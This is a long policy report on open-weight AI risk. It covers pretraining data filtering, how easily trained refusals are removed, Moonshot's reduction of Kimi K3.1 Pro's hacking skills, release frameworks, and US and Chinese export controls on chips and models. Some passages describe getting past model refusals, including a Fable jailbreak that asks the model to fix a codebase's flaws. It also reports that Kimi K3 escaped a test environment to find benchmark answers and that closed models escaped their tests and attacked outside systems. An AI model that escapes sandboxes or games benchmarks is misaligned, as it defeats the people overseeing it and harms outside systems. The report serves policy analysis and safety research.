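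A scan that finds a model server might reveal the model's name, but usually not who owns the server, what instructions the model follows or what people ask it. Sending the model test questions without the owner's permission could be illegal in some countries. Repeated scans are most useful for following trends, such as whether a new tool is spreading. The developer of ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, withdrew its code in October because of misuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Scans are one of the few ways to see whether the withdrawal had any effect.

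### A tax that self-hosting would escape

The lack of central records is also a problem for economic policy. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research into a tax on AI tokens, which could protect public revenue if AI replaces workers who pay income tax. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe ten cents for every dollar it charged for tokens.

The company could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the model check the figures in stages:

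1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors examine how the model generates its answers.

Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so enforcing the tax today would require the most intrusive stage. AI companies would resist that stage because it exposes trade secrets.

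All three stages rely on a cloud company between the AI company and the government. A business that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines has no such intermediary, which Irwin and colleagues name as a core problem for their scheme. The business also buys no tokens that could be taxed. By making purchased tokens more expensive, the tax would give businesses a new reason to host their own models, which would reduce the share of the country's AI use that the government could see or tax.

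Irwin and colleagues suggest research into monitoring the hardware instead. Governments could keep an international register of advanced chips, and the chips themselves might provide secure evidence of how their owners use them. A register could help tax officials find a company with enough servers to run Kimi K3. It would be far less useful for a model like Muse Glimmer, which runs on a gaming graphics card.

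## Safeguards that have to be built in before release

A model running on a machine that no outsider can monitor has only the safeguards its developer built into the weights before publishing them. Providers of closed models also rely on safeguards that run on their own servers, but these safeguards are not part of the weights.

### What travels with the weights

The table compares four safeguards in a closed service and in a downloaded copy.

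| Safeguard | In a closed service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | The provider runs them | Gone, unless a host runs its own |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | The developer can supply a filter, but the user can leave it off |
| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | Still present, but the user can remove them |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Part of the weights | Still present until someone trains the model to fill them |

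Tse and colleagues think supplying a filter is still worthwhile because it prevents accidents, deters unskilled abusers, and gives a hospital or small business something to build on.

Trained refusals are also weak because developers usually add them after the model has learned the dangerous material. The training changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Someone who holds the weights can therefore remove the refusals cheaply, and AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals without removing them.

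### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A more durable approach is to filter the material out of the training text before pretraining, the first stage of training, so that the model never learns it. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) reports that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it.

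The main experiment of 2025, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues), used a list of telltale terms to find and remove dangerous documents before training a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting model withstood about ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, asked whether developers should drop whole documents or only the dangerous words inside them. They could not afford to train models large enough to have truly dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The experiment had four steps:

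1. A small classifier labelled each token in a large collection of educational web pages as medical or not, using the words on both sides. A word like "virus" needs this context because it may refer to a disease or to a computer program.
2. Rathi and Radford either dropped medical documents or hid only the medical tokens.
3. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each version of the text and on the unfiltered original.
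4. They tested the models on medical text and exam questions, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

Hiding individual tokens worked far better than dropping whole documents. The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, while dropping documents was equivalent to a thirtyfold cut in computing power. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and lost nothing in other subjects. The difference may come from stray passages in documents on other topics. GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents, and a document filter must either keep such phrases or remove a lot of harmless text with them.

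Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one. For comparison, they did the same to a model that had undergone unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text to recover as the unlearned one. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, so it is hard to judge how durable a model's filtering is unless the developer explains how it was done.

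Filtering set larger models back more, but they also needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their original training. Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as Rathi and Radford's largest model, so extrapolating these results to it is guesswork.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can still learn to recognise and refuse questions about a subject that token filtering has removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. But filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach one to discuss some filtered topics and refuse the rest.

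In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text while repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. Stronger suppression also somewhat weakened the abilities the models were supposed to keep, though this trade-off was less severe in larger models.

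These multiples are large because the other safeguards are so weak. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing filtering in a language model took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens. South Korea trained its A.X K1 model on roughly 30,000 times as many tokens. The same study removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at viral proteins and no worse at others, but one full fine-tuning run on the excluded proteins cost about $50 in chip time, which a state laboratory could easily afford. With biological models of this size, an amateur would probably find fine-tuning easier than knowing what to do with the result.

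Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it gets after release, such as a document that somebody supplies or that it finds with a search tool. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but for this reason they advise developers not to rely on it alone.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried something similar on one of the strongest open-weight models. Its Kimi blog explains that it made Kimi K3.1 Pro by putting Kimi K3 through much more post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a developer builds up particular skills. The model became better at attacking software as this training increased. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both for the open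 release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choice. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, the released version on 81% and Kimi K3 on 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

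The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. They undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so most of the new hacking skill must have come from elsewhere, probably from general training in coding and long tasks. Even a model at Kimi K3's level would not be safe, since Kimi K3 had taken over a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to NIST's account of the British and American tests.

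Moonshot's result is much weaker than the medical ones, probably for two reasons. Moonshot cut material only from the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned in pretraining. Hacking is also harder to separate from the skills a developer wants to keep. A model can write good software without knowing any medicine, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one. Filtering therefore looks more promising against biological misuse than against hacking. Moonshot's figures also don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the lost 9.5 points, though it would probably take less than for a model pretrained on filtered text, because K3.1 Pro still has the pretrained knowledge.

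Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. By the company's own assessment, K3.1 Pro met that aim because it trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as those checking old software that nobody else reviews.

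### Hardening a finished model, then attacking it

A developer that has already trained its model on unfiltered data can try to make the safeguards harder to remove, ideally so that removing them takes about as much work as training the model again. Results have been poor. Unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge from a model, seems mostly to hide it, and people have recovered the knowledge with very little further training. Tse and colleagues add that a model good at learning from its instructions can regain the erased information from a prompt.

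Two other ideas are at an early stage. A developer could confine a dangerous skill to one part of the network during pretraining and leave that part out of the release. Researchers have done this only in small models. The developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only after an authorised chip unlocks them, but nobody has shown this working at frontier scale. An encrypted model would no longer be open in the usual sense, because the developer would decide who could use it.

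Reviewers have also overestimated such defences because their tests were too weak. A developer can guard against this by attacking its own model, as a demanding auditor would, before deciding whether to publish it. In 2025 OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, fine-tuning it for biological and cyber misuse. It compared the fine-tuned model with other open and closed models to estimate how much an abuser would gain over what was already available. OpenAI published the study on the day it released the weights.

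The results of a pre-release safeguard test go out of date because attackers can apply methods invented after the release. The testers may also be less skilled or less patient than the attackers, and the company that runs the test wants to release the model. For open models that would be more capable than the best closed ones, Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

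Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with security partners, then opened it to users of its own service, and then published the weights. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Z.ai also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before the weights came out. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users of its apps and API 12 days before it published the weights.

Releasing a model in stages lets defenders fix known flaws before attackers get it. Staging doesn't help with flaws discovered later, and it leaves no safeguard in the model after the last stage.

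A developer can choose a middle option between a closed service and a public download by sharing the weights only with approved users, such as auditors and university laboratories. This preserves much of the research value, but it works only while every recipient keeps the files private.

Withholding the weights is the only choice a developer can later reverse. Alibaba withheld those of its latest flagship Qwen model. This disadvantages researchers and the national programmes that adapt foreign models, as it did when Meta kept Muse Spark closed.

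### How Concordia AI and Z.ai would decide

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to turn these options into a procedure. It covers only open-weight models near the frontier in some dangerous field, and asks developers to weigh four things:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who might cause harm with it, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's own.
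- **Enabling capability:** what the model could do after a skilled attacker had modified it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society could withstand the harm and recover.

The first three together make up the exposure that a release creates, and resilience determines how much exposure is acceptable. Developers judge them together, without a separate pass mark for each. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't use account bans or server-side filters to reduce the risk.

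The judgment puts a model in one of three zones. The developer publishes the weights in the green zone, stages or restricts the release in the yellow zone, and suspends it in the red zone. A model belongs in the green zone only if its risk would still be broadly acceptable after someone had stripped its safeguards.

However, the framework doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be, so two developers could follow it in good faith and reach opposite decisions. Resilience is especially hard to apply because a published model reaches every country at once, and a level of hacking skill that a large bank can withstand may be ruinous for a small hospital elsewhere.

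Tse and colleagues leave out extra precautions against loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. They see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk, and promise to add the precautions if such evidence appears. Developers would still have to respect the general limits on loss of control in a companion framework.

The recent record partly supports them. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online, but closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI also escaped their tests in 2026 and attacked outside systems, which Kimi K3 did not try to do. Openness does not seem to make such behaviour more likely, but Moonshot could not have halted the copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines. That is a good reason for extra caution even if the odds of an escape are the same. The exclusion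 is therefore hard to reconcile with the framework's emphasis on releases that nobody can reverse.

### When other developers publish without safeguards

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most such measures were voluntary. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can therefore publish a model of a kind that another has judged too dangerous to release.

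Moonshot's own figures give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Attackers can choose the best open model available, which on Moonshot's test was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%. The uncut version of Moonshot's model scored 90.5%, so withholding it lowered the best score available to attackers by about five points, half the drop in the score of Moonshot's own model. If DeepSeek had already published a model scoring 91%, the cuts would have made no difference on this measure.

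The benefit of restraint thus depends on the most capable developer that does not join in. Restraint can still help, because few companies publish models near the frontier. Tencent also reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Ding and Anderson connect Chinese developers' recent caution to their government's proposed export controls. Companies that expect the same rule may hold back together even if each would hesitate to do so alone. DeepSeek's restraint matters most, because the attackers whom CrowdStrike and the FBI studied had already settled on its models.

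Comparing each release with what is already available can let the total risk grow a great deal without any single company doing something that looks reckless. If a company may publish anything slightly weaker than the best existing model, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Tse and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. But that trend depends on every developer's releases, and each developer decides only on its own.

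## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

The American government can't order a Chinese company to hold back a model, but since 2022 it has tried to keep Chinese companies from getting the chips to train new ones, because chips are much easier to control than model weights.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the ones used in large clusters, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. American export law covers some foreign products made with American technology, so it can apply to these chips even if neither the factory nor the buyer is in the United States. A chip covered by the law remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

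Officials can also count chips. The South Korean consortium needed up to 1,536 of them to train A.X K1, and it would have had to buy as many again to double its cluster. By contrast, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB, so they fit on a single disk, and copying them costs almost nothing.

Control over chips can still fail if someone smuggles them or if their owner lets a foreign customer use them over the internet.

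### The controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and of equipment for making them, on October 7, 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. A year later it extended the licence requirement to chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

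American policy has been less steady since. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule also restricted the weights of advanced closed models but not the publication of open ones, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on China by moving some chip sales to case-by-case review, with caps on volume and checks on remote users.

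A draft of another worldwide export-control system appeared in February 2026 and soon disappeared from the government's regulatory tracker. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that it would have sped up approval for up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and required buyers of larger numbers to accept American inspections.

### Renting chips in a third country

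For years American officials treated the renting of computing power as outside their rules. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export law did not cover a company that only provided computing capacity, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule of 2023 did not expressly say whether chips "for an entity" in China included chips that a Chinese company rented. Developers could therefore use a route with three steps:

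1. A company in Thailand or Malaysia bought servers containing advanced American chips, which it could lawfully do.
2. A Chinese developer rented time on them and sent its code and training data over the internet.
3. The chips trained the model, and the developer downloaded the weights.

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation on American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI laboratory is headquartered there. That figure is weak evidence of where the chips are, since a company can buy them through Singapore and install them elsewhere. Fedasiuk acknowledges that it is hard to say how much computing power Chinese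 developers rent in the region.

Kimi K3 is the best-known alleged case. On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot launched the model, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the company of acquiring servers with GB300 chips. He added that it had used similar servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Fedasiuk went further in November, saying that Moonshot had trained K3 on the Thai servers and attributing this to the White House. But Kratsios did not name K3 when he discussed Thailand, and he described training only as the likely purpose of the servers.

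Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Nvidia's chief executive at the time disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*), though Nvidia has an interest in fewer limits on its sales. The claim about where K3 was trained is therefore an official allegation that outsiders have not been able to confirm.

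The two parts of the allegation also differ in law. Selling GB300 servers to Moonshot would have required a licence wherever Moonshot kept them, but renting time on a Thai company's servers was a practice that BIS had long treated as outside its rules.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how difficult it can be to tell renting from smuggling. It rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and American officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to Global News. Singapore investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia had been sent to another country. Renting out computing power gives a company a legitimate reason to order chips in bulk, and the order looks the same to the seller whether the chips will stay in Malaysia or be shipped elsewhere.

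### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against remote access on November 16, 2026. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip sales by renting computing power in other countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule came into force on November 19, when the government published it in its official journal, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, though Global News reported that it took effect immediately. Reports also differ about a 90-day grace period. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. On Morrison Foerster's narrower reading, it applies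 to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the companies the rule targets, which have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Suppliers with chips in transit have 30 days to complete the delivery.

Under the central provision, a seller of chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if it knows that the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to covered companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit applies to all of a data centre's covered customers combined.

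A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's B200 can perform 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The National Law Review divided the limit by the TPP of several chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
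| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Press reports give different figures for the limit because they are counting different chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 advanced chips, which matches the B200. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750, which matches the older H100 and H200.

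A seller must now check the customers of the data centre it supplies. It has to obtain the data centre's own records of those checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt. Without that presumption, a seller could avoid the licence requirement by not asking about the data centre's customers.

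The checks extend to indirect customers. If a data centre rents only to a firm in Singapore, and that firm trains models for a Chinese company, the firm's use can still count towards the limit, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also applies to installed chips. If an operator begins to provide covered companies with more than the permitted amount, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips.

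The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. It also exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, as long as the supplier files a report.

BIS also says that part of this was already law. It reads the 2023 rule as having always required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has asked violators to report themselves. Whether anyone broke that rule in the Thai case would depend on Moonshot's share of the data centre's computing power, which Kratsios did not give.

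The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over renting computing power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. If a court decided that BIS needed the new statute, the limit on renting might be struck down, though the older controls on selling chips would survive.

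### What 330 chips can train

The limit restricts how many chips a data centre may make available, without directly restricting the size of the model they train. To see what it allows, suppose a Chinese developer rents 330 B200 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their peak speed:

330 × (4.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations

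That is a twentieth of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to give the government information. The same chips would take more than five years to reach that level. The estimate is on the high side, since a developer training with 16-bit arithmetic would get only half as many operations.

The allowance is still more than twice the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations used for A.X K1. One data centre can therefore give a Chinese developer enough computing power for a model on the scale of a large national project, without a licence under the new provision.

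Better algorithms loosen the limit, but newer chips do not, because a faster chip uses up more of it. If algorithms continue to halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, in two years 5 × 10²⁴ operations would do what 4 × 10²⁵ do now. BIS would have to lower the limit regularly to keep it equally strict.

### If a developer splits its demand

The limit applies to each data centre, so a developer could try to rent a permitted amount from many of them. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, it would need about 6,400 B200 chips, or 330 from each of 20 operators.

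The rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one Chinese customer's computing across them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked sites are those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital connections.

The case is harder if a developer rents chips from twenty unrelated operators and joins them to train one model. BIS could argue that the developer had linked the sites, but each operator might know only that a customer was renting 330 chips. A seller's duty depends on what it knows, and the provision sets no limit on what one developer may rent in total.

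Distance makes it hard to split the training of one large model between sites, because the chips exchange results constantly and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Developers can make the exchanges less frequent, but this usually makes training less efficient. Other work is easy to split, such as testing ideas on small models, generating synthetic training text and answering customers' requests. The rule is therefore likely to obstruct the pretraining of a large model much more than the rest of a developer's work.

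BIS's reading of the older rule makes it harder to split chips across sites. A developer renting 330 chips at a site with fewer than 660 similar chips would be using more than half of the site's computing power, so the chips would need a licence even though the new limit allowed them. To avoid this, the 20 sites would need at least 13,200 chips between them, with other customers using those the developer didn't rent. This favours large operators, which are also more likely to have staff checking who their customers are.

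The result depends on how many of these arrangements investigators can find. Fedasiuk considers the rule a major step but says it will "come down to enforcement".

### The five named countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion through these countries higher than normal and can add other countries. Fedasiuk describes the four Asian countries as hubs for smuggling or renting chips and sees Brazil as the outlier, though it has looser rules on disclosing who runs a company.

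A national programme in one of these countries now needs American permission to buy even a small cluster. BIS decides each case partly on how well the country enforces export controls and how closely it cooperates with American officials. So a Thai university training a Thai language model could wait longer for its chips because of what a commercial data centre elsewhere in Thailand did.

Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, so an American cloud company can expand in Singapore more easily than a local competitor. This gives a ministry that wants computing power quickly a new reason to rent from the American company, although many national programmes set out to reduce that dependence.

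The loss should be small at first for programmes that adapt foreign open-weight models, because fine-tuning needs few chips and installed chips keep working. Programmes that train models from scratch would lose more. The rule could also help some programmes, since operators that lose Chinese customers may offer their spare capacity to local customers at lower prices.

Host governments have their own reasons to look more closely at data centres. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. According to the same article, the US Commerce Department could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The United Arab Emirates, where Abu Dhabi is building its cloud, also needs licences except for transactions among preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

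### Why a finished model escapes

Chip controls can work only until training ends. Kimi K3 had been available to download for months when the new rule took effect. If investigators proved that Moonshot had trained it on illegally obtained chips, they could prosecute the suppliers or make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but neither penalty would remove K3 from the computers of people who had downloaded it. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's view that governments "can't stop software at the border" and have to harden their defences.

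Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Sixteen B200 chips, with 192 GB of memory each, could hold Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights and leave room for users' conversations. A Chinese company could therefore run about 20 copies in a foreign data centre without exceeding the limit. Anyone outside the covered countries could rent or buy hardware for as many copies as they could afford, subject to ordinary chip licences.

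Published weights can also reduce the need for chips in the next project. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and other developers can start from K3 without repeating its pretraining. The controls most affect developers that want to train a new, larger base model. K3.1 Pro isn't evidence of whether the controls work, because Moonshot released its weights two weeks before the rule took effect. Better evidence will come from Chinese base models that begin training after the 90-day period ends in February 2027.

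## Export controls on models and their weights

Chip controls do not restrict the export of existing models, so the American and Chinese governments have both tried to control models directly. A government can require a licence to send weights abroad, or to let foreigners use a model that stays on its developer's servers. The United States has tried both kinds of control, while China proposes to control only the weights.

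### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with chips, but it also added model weights, as entry 4E091, to the list of technologies that need an American export licence. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That was roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, so few models, if any, would have needed a licence at first.

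The entry exempted "published" weights, meaning those that anyone may obtain and pass on. A company would have needed a licence to send a covered model to one foreign customer, but not to post the same files publicly on Hugging Face. This follows from a general principle of American export law, which does not cover information that is already public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the principle to First Amendment values of free access to information. Politics probably also played a part. Just Security gives the backlash against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, as one reason the Biden administration exempted open models.

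*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. That is fair for open-weight models, but the rule would have applied to a closed developer that sent a covered model's weights to a foreign data centre to run it there. The Trump administration rescinded the rule, including its entry for weights, in May 2025.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

Thirteen months later the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two models, but no entry on its list covered them, so it used an "is informed" letter. BIS can send such a letter to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for some export.

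Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12, days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person worldwide, including its own foreign employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

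The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. A provider knows a customer's account, payment details and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic believed that the government had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same simple flaws without a jailbreak. The company suspected that no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks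 would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument fits the wider evidence on safeguards, and the government published no technical case against it.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on June 26 he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Fable returned worldwide the next day. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says that it came back with additional safeguards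 and that Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Neither model needed a licence by then, so the limit on Mythos must have had another basis.

None of this appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Acting by letter let the department move within days of a release, but it left customers with no warning and no published reasons to contest. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron told President Trump, at a lunch with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, that American power to cut off access to AI models would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on those models.

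Lawfare reports that the day after the letter, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could download across borders. GLM-5.2 was only as good at hacking as the older Claude Opus 4.6, so the order held back some hacking ability that nobody could get from a downloadable model. It also kept that ability from defenders in allied countries, for almost three weeks in Fable's case.

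### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter relied on a reading of export law that the department had not used before. It named both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to a foreigner inside the country. The law calls the second a deemed export because it treats the release as a shipment to that person's home country.

Handing over a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology, since whoever has them has the whole working model. Harvard Law Review accepts this for any Anthropic employee who works with the weights directly. It is much harder to argue that serving an ordinary customer counts as one. Someone in Paris who sends Fable a prompt gets text back and never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology.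 It had long classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and Chinese developers relied on that position when they rented chips in Southeast Asia.

The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can gain some of a model's ability without its weights, through distillation. Anthropic itself has complained of this. Harvard Law Review compares the problem to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write, but not object code, which computers run, even though engineers can laboriously recover source code from object code. It argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a model a controlled release. The analogy seems sound for a customer who sends a few prompts a day but is weaker for one who sends millions. A narrower order aimed at such high-volume customers would have been easier to defend.

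Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. The user does receive the answer. Another article in Just Security supports the concern behind this theory, arguing that frontier models can probably produce technical information that the arms-export rules already cover, and that those rules suit single transfers between known parties better than a system answering anonymous users on demand. But the June letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers, so it can't easily rest on this theory.

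The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the order awkwardly. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a fixed set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which is closer to the order's purpose but doesn't settle whether access is an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which made it less likely that a court would have to decide the question. It therefore remains open for the next letter, and the November rule on remote access to chips raises a similar doubt.

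### Which models China's draft would cover

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Recent additions have mostly been industrial processes in which Chinese companies lead the world, such as refining rare earths and making battery materials. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of which concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the 23 would be prohibited and 17 restricted, meaning exporters would need a licence.

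The Chinese government had been promising both openness and control for some time. Webster (2026) pointed out in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Xi Jinping had called for open source in a July speech and, in his next point, for security and controllability.

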